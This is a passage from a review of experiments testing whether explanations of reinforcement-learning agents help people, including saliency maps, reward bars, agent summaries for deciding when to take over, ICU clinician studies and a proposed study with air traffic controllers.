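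People's confidence was a guide to their accuracy only when they saw the video. Their accuracy then rose from 31 per cent when they were "unconfident" to 60 per cent when they were "very confident", excluding five "very unconfident" answers. When they saw the description of the next action, only 21 per cent of the 48 "very confident" answers were right. Someone using that description at work would not be able to rely on their confidence to notice a mistake.

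The saliency map seems to have misled people in a consistent way. The most common answer was wrong for all four goals. For example, people most often thought the agent trying to lose a life was trying to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that saliency maps work only if the network relies on the same features that the viewer considers important for the same goal.

Even with the video, only 44 people in 100 got at least three of the four questions right, compared with 9 for expected rewards, 8 for the next action, 5 for the saliency map and about 5 expected from guessing. Accuracy with the video ranged from 69 per cent for the goal of eating energy pills and ghosts to 41 per cent for eating dots, because the agents' strategies overlapped.

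The advantage of expected rewards over the next-action description is less certain. Even if all the answers were independent, a gap of about 6 points would not quite be statistically significant. Some participants also found the survey confusing, and it had no attention checks after the opening questions. These flaws probably lowered the scores, but they don't explain why people were so confident.

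### Reward bars, saliency maps or both

Anderson and colleagues used two measures and got different results. They built a small strategy game in which an agent must attack one of four objects at each decision. The agent gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its friends take damage.

The agent used reward decomposition with six kinds of reward, which the interface showed as bars. To make the saliency maps, the researchers altered one property of an object, such as its health, and measured how much the agent's output changed. The 124 participants were students who had never taken an AI course and were not majoring in computer science. Each saw the bars, the maps, both or neither.

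For each of 14 decisions, students predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw its choice and any explanation. At the end, they wrote a description of how the agent made decisions, which the researchers scored against a list of correct ideas.

Students with both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than students with neither (p = 0.005). Overall, students who saw bars also did better than those who didn't (p = 0.012). The evidence that saliency maps helped was weaker (p = 0.086).

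The bars also exposed a fault. The agent often predicted heavy penalties for harming its friends even when it was about to attack an enemy, because its learning algorithm counted the random moves it made while exploring, some of which had hit friends. Eight students noticed this, and all of them had seen the bars. Anderson and colleagues picked this theme out of 18 because it differed between groups, so the count is only suggestive. The difference makes sense, though, since a saliency map shows how strongly an input matters but not which penalties the agent predicts.

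Students with both explanations did not have the same advantage when predicting the agent's decisions. At three of the 14 decisions, they did worst and students with neither explanation did best. At one of these, students without explanations applied a simple rule, that the agent attacks the weakest enemy, which happened to be right. Students with both explanations tried to take everything into account. They had eight minutes for most decisions, far more than a controller would have, but they ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups together. So an explanation can help people describe an agent in general but make it harder for them to predict its next move.

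### Deciding when to rely on an agent

People who supervise an agent have to know when to step in. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, model this decision by letting the person take control at any step, for a fixed number of steps, at a cost c. Taking over is worthwhile only if it raises the expected total reward by more than c. For example, if it would raise the total from 2 to 9, it is worthwhile when c is 5 but not when c is 8.

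To help people choose, Menkes and colleagues show them a summary of the agent's past behaviour in a simulated car, consisting of five short episodes. The researchers select the episodes by training a simple program on each candidate summary and measuring how well it then predicts the agent's actions in other situations. They assume that a summary that trains the program well will also teach people a lot.

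The experiment used an agent with a deliberate fault. It drove well in three of the four lanes, but in the leftmost lane it followed a crude policy built around a single action, either accelerating or braking. The 160 participants saw either a high-scoring or a low-scoring summary. Then, for each of ten pairs of paused scenes, they chose the scene where they would take over. Only five pairs had a right answer, and people who saw the high-scoring summary did significantly better on those (p = 0.02).

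The experiment shows that a well-chosen summary is better than a badly chosen one, but it doesn't show that either is better than no summary, because every participant saw one. Participants didn't drive the car or face a penalty for taking over. They also had to pick exactly one scene from each pair, so they couldn't intervene too often, and intervening too often is half of the problem that the cost c is meant to represent.

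In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) gave people a decision with money at stake. They analysed data from 280 people who corrected an agent's moves in a small grid with coloured balls and lava. After each of five rounds, the system proposed a new policy that fitted the corrections. Most participants then watched the old and new policies side by side and chose one. Depending on their group, they saw the policies run on the board where they had just made corrections, a random board, or the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A control group was only told that the agent had changed.

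When the new policy was worse overall, people who watched it on the board with the largest difference rejected it 72.7 per cent of the time. Those who watched it on the corrected board rejected it only 42.0 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Yet the two groups were about equally satisfied with their explanations, giving average ratings of 4.90 and 4.98. People who saw the corrected board also felt more strongly that they could see how their feedback had changed the agent. Their impression was accurate for that board, but they were wrong to judge the whole policy by it.

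At the end, participants could play for their bonus themselves or let the agent play for them. In the largest-difference group, those who let the agent play had better agents than those who didn't. This was not true in the other groups. This tests calibrated trust because it compares people's choices with how good their agents were.

To find the board with the largest difference, however, the system must score both policies using a reward that reflects what the user wants. Solomon and colleagues could do this because they had set the reward themselves. A system that already had this reward could calculate which policy was better and tell the user. In practice, the system would have to estimate the reward, and a bad estimate might lead it to choose an unhelpful board.

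### Trust without better decisions

Experiments with clinicians are the best evidence on expert users, and several use the AI Clinician, the sepsis model described earlier. Nobody knows the best treatment for a given sepsis patient, so these experiments mostly measure how much the system influences clinicians' decisions rather than whether those decisions are correct.

Sivaraman and colleagues found that clinicians chose the AI's treatment about 42 per cent of the time, with or without an explanation. Clinicians who had not seen the recommendation chose the same treatment 33 per cent of the time, a difference of two decisions out of the 24 made with each version. The chart of patient measurements raised clinicians' confidence and their ratings of the AI's usefulness. However, everyone saw the versions in the same order, so growing familiarity may explain some of the increase.

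A study that records only whether users accepted or rejected advice also misses partial acceptance. Half of the 24 clinicians sometimes took only part of the advice, for instance by giving the recommended fluid but withholding the blood-pressure drug. Sivaraman and colleagues call this negotiation.

A larger experiment had a similar result. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) had 86 intensive care doctors prescribe for 16 patients each. The AI Clinician's recommendation shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour compared with no advice, or 85 when a chart of the most important measurements was added. There was no correlation between how useful doctors said the explanation was and how closely they followed the advice. Some commented that the listed measurements made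 no physiological sense.

More influence would not necessarily have been better, since explanations can make people follow bad advice. Nagendran and colleagues describe an earlier non-medical experiment in which an explanation moved people closer to the AI's answer whether the explanation was good or poor. They also cite a study of a tool for choosing psychiatric drugs, in which explanations did not keep clinicians from being misled by deliberately bad recommendations. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports a case in which trust did not lead to more accurate decisions, and notes that user studies often give inconsistent results.

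A test can detect misplaced trust only if the agent is sometimes wrong. Suppose an agent is right in 90 per cent of cases, and people working with it make the right decision in 80 per cent. An explanation that persuades them to accept every recommendation would raise their score to 90 per cent, and a researcher might conclude that it improved their judgement. Separate results for the cases where the agent was wrong would show that they no longer caught any of its mistakes.

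In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) placed 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a nurse played by a researcher, and a screen showing safe and unsafe recommendations that the researchers had written. The doctors said they would stop 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations, but also 29 per cent of the safe ones. Every doctor saw four explanations beside each recommendation, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations helped.

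Eye-tracking glasses produced usable recordings for half of the doctors. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, report that these 19 doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, but almost entirely at the recommendation. They did not clearly look more at the explanations, though the sample was too small to rule out a difference. Ratings were again a poor guide to behaviour. The doctors rated examples from the training data as the least useful explanation, yet these drew more gaze for their size than the other three explanations. Gaze is also an imperfect measure, because people may look longer at something they find hard to read.

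### Students, crowd workers and language models as substitutes

Among these experiments, most of those with right or wrong answers used students or people recruited online. Such participants are easier to find than controllers or intensive care doctors, and they are a good choice when the explanations are meant for the public. They can also reveal basic failures. If hundreds of people can't tell an agent's goal from a saliency map, there is little reason to expect that a busy operator could.

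Positive results from crowd workers transfer less well to experts. A crowd worker who has to identify a goal has little to go on except the explanation, while an operator also has years of experience and other sources of information. In the study by Sivaraman and colleagues, 11 of the 24 clinicians said they would want to gather more information at the bedside, such as from an ultrasound scan. An explanation that strongly influences a crowd worker may therefore have little effect on an expert who already has a plan.

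*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes a study of 36 people with varied backgrounds who used a tool that builds models automatically. Only the machine learning experts came to understand better how the tool learned. So developers are also poor substitutes for operators when testing explanations, even if the operators are experts in their own field.

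Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose to do without people in the main test. In their planned benchmark, EvalXRL, a language model that writes code does the fixing:

1. The researchers insert a fault into an agent's training code or environment. For example, they lower the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.3, so that the agent settles for small nearby rewards.
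2. The language model receives the code, the broken agent and one explanation method, which it can use repeatedly to test its ideas about the fault.
3. It submits a repaired agent, and a separate program measures how well that agent performs.

The repair score is

(repaired − broken) / (healthy − broken)

limited to the range from 0 to 1. If the broken agent earns 8, a healthy one 20 and the repaired one 17, the score is 0.75. If the language model reaches only 14 without an explanation, which is a score of 0.5, the explanation method has contributed 0.25. This subtraction matters because the model may already recognize common bugs from its own training data. Another run, in which the model is told what the bug is, separates the difficulty of finding a fault from the difficulty of fixing it.

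Rachum and colleagues present a design and three hypotheses but have no findings yet. One hypothesis is that some explanations will make repairs worse by drawing attention to a symptom that isn't the cause.

Any results would apply mainly to developers, and to coding models that debug agents for them. They would be weak evidence about controllers, doctors or patients, who don't repair agents and need explanations for other reasons. Rachum and colleagues call the benchmark a filter, not a substitute for people, and suggest comparing it with the judgements of about 12 human programmers. They also argue that a method that fails with the language model is unlikely to help a person. That seems too strong, because people learned most about the Ms. Pac-Man agents from a video, and a coding model might make little use of one.

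There is already some evidence that explanations help people find faults. Rachum and colleagues cite an experiment by Olson and colleagues with a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship. Among non-experts who saw images of how the game would have to change for the agent to act differently, the share who identified the flaw rose from 57 to 90 per cent.

### The missing comparison

None of the experiments cited here compares an explanation designed with its users against one added later for the same agent. Anderson and colleagues' experiment comes closest, because their agent had to learn the reward bars during training, while the researchers computed the saliency maps afterwards. But no intended users helped design either. The bars and maps also contain different information, so we can't tell from the results whether the bars were useful because they were built in. And the maps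 depended on the agent's design, since the researchers computed one set for each reward bar.

A proper test has to vary two things separately: whether the explanation is built in, and whether users helped to design it. With air traffic controllers, there would be four versions:

| | Researchers decide alone | Controllers help decide before training |
|---|---|---|
| Added after training | Researchers choose a post-hoc display | Controllers and researchers choose one together |
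| Built in | Researchers choose how to split the reward | Controllers help choose how to split it |

Keeping the agent the same is hard, because a built-in explanation normally changes how the agent learns. Reward decomposition can avoid this problem. Suppose the researchers want separate values for progress, the zone, the edge and the exit, while the controllers want only "route" and "safety". One agent can learn all four values. Adding progress to exit gives route, and adding zone to edge gives safety. These sums are exact because all four values describe the same future actions. All four versions can then explain the same agent, as long as the people designing the post-hoc displays never see the separate values.

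The study should test controllers who had no role in the design, including a fifth group that gets no explanation. They should decide whether to follow the agent's advice in simulated traffic where the agent is sometimes wrong and the researchers know the better instruction. The main result would be how often controllers accept bad advice and reject good advice, with time taken and ratings as secondary results.

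Such an experiment is feasible but expensive. To have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in correct decisions from 70 to 80 per cent, it needs about 290 independent answers on each side of a comparison. Answers from the same person are correlated, so if each controller makes 20 decisions and the correlation between them is 0.1, each side needs about 42 people. Every controller in the four versions counts towards both comparisons, so about 84 would be enough, plus the group without explanations. Ideally several teams would design each version, since a single team might be unusually good or bad at making displays.

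Keeping the agent the same also leaves out some possible benefits of joint design. If controllers ask to see a route, their team may build an agent that plans routes, and that agent might fly better or worse. To measure this, researchers would have to let each team train its own agent, then compare how well controllers and agents perform together. Some controllers should use each agent without its explanation, to separate the effect of a better explanation from the effect of a better agent.
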